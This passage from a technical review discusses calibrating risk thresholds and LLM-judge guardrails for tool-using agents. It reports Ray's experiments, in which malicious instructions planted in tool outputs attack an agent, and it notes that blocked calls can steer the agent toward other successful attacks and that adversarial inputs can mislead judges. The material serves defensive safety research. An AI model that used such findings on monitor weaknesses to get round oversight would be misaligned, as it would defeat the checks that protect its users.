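A warning system can also change how people behave before any alarm sounds. If drivers pay less attention because they trust the alarm, the base rate may rise from 10% to 15%. With the same miss rate and fallback, the remaining risk would rise from 1.45% to about 2.2%. The miss rate could change too, because inattentive drivers face different dangers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, set a threshold that keeps the risk within a limit even though people react to it. They start with the safest threshold and loosen it in steps, collecting new data each time. A new threshold is acceptable only if

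observed loss + allowance for sampling error + τ × size of the step ≤ α.

The observed loss is what the new threshold would have produced on the latest data. τ must be larger than the greatest increase in loss that changed behaviour can cause per unit of loosening. If the limit is 5%, the observed loss is 3% and the allowance for sampling error is 1%, the step must be small enough that changed behaviour can add at most another 1%. With a chosen confidence, the loss then stays within the limit at every threshold along the way.

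The method was designed for decisions such as which applicants should receive credit, and Li and colleagues tested it on predictions of loan defaults. The true strength of people's reactions is usually unknown, so the user has to estimate τ from knowledge of the problem. The method deals with changing behaviour but not with missing outcomes, because it assumes that the outcome of every sampled case is available. If an alarm always sounded at first, the user would see only what happens to drivers who have been warned.

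### Guardrails for agents that use tools

Missing outcomes are less of a problem for a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions. A person can often tell from the proposal alone that an action is harmful, for example a payment to the wrong account. It is harder to know what the agent will do after the guardrail blocks an action.

Ray studied both the judges that score such actions and the agents' behaviour once a guardrail was in place. In the test of 23 judges described earlier, every judge had to block everything at a 5% limit because, as Ray notes, there were too few violations for calibration. A flawless judge would have had to do the same, so the result does not measure the judges' quality. Three more violations, split evenly, would have allowed a less drastic threshold.

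More data would not have fixed every problem. There were enough violations for a 10% limit, but at that limit a judge based on Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) blocked 78% of the harmless instructions while missing 1% of the violations. These instructions were short and had no context, and some are harmful only because of who gave them. On a smaller set of tool calls that included their details, a judge based on Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) blocked only 3% of the harmless calls at the same limit and missed 6.4% of the violations.

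In the second part of the study, Ray placed guardrails inside a running agent. The agent, also based on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, worked on banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while text from its tools contained malicious instructions. Ray ran 949 episodes without a guardrail and 949 with each of two guardrails. Both guardrails used fixed thresholds, so the results do not test the 5% calibration.

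| Guardrail | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented far more attacks, largely because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. In a separate test, Ray showed judges 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call came from the user's request and the other from untrusted text. The 3-billion-parameter judge gave both calls the same score in 108 pairs. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the call from untrusted text as more dangerous in 116 pairs.

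On the office tasks, where the base rate is close to zero, none of the 560 attacks succeeded even without a guardrail, so there was nothing to prevent. The stricter guardrail still blocked 85% of the calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

### Attacks that appear after a block

Ray also repeated the 389 episodes of the other three kinds, with and without each guardrail, and compared the results pair by pair. The stricter guardrail prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. The lighter guardrail prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present, which offset most of its benefit. Ray attributes these added successes to feedback, in which a blocked call sends the agent down a different path where another attack succeeds.

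Some of the 5 and 22 new attacks may be due to chance rather than blocking. Without a guardrail, the same 389 episodes had 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second, so at least 7 episodes had a different outcome even though nothing was blocked. On the travel tasks, the lighter guardrail never blocked a call, yet successful attacks rose from 8 to 9. Comparing a second set of unguarded episodes in the same way would show how many of the new attacks to attribute to blocking.

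The theoretical point does not depend on these counts. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a guardrail. After a block, one proposes something harmless and the other may propose a new violation. Records of unguarded runs and the judge's error rates are the same for both agents, so they cannot show how well a guardrail will work. They do not determine r in the formula. If a guardrail has an independent 5% chance of missing each harmful action, an agent that makes ten harmful attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

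A guardrail that remembers what it has blocked can block fewer harmless proposals while staying within the same risk limit. In a small mathematical model of Ray's, an agent makes a second proposal after a block. The second proposal is harmful 60% of the time if the first had a high danger score and 2% of the time if the first had a low one, but it receives the same score in both cases. To keep the risk per run within 5%, a guardrail with a memory blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, while one that applies the same threshold at both steps blocks 1.14.

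All these calculations assume the judge makes its usual errors, but calibration on ordinary cases does not protect against inputs that someone has chosen to mislead the judge.
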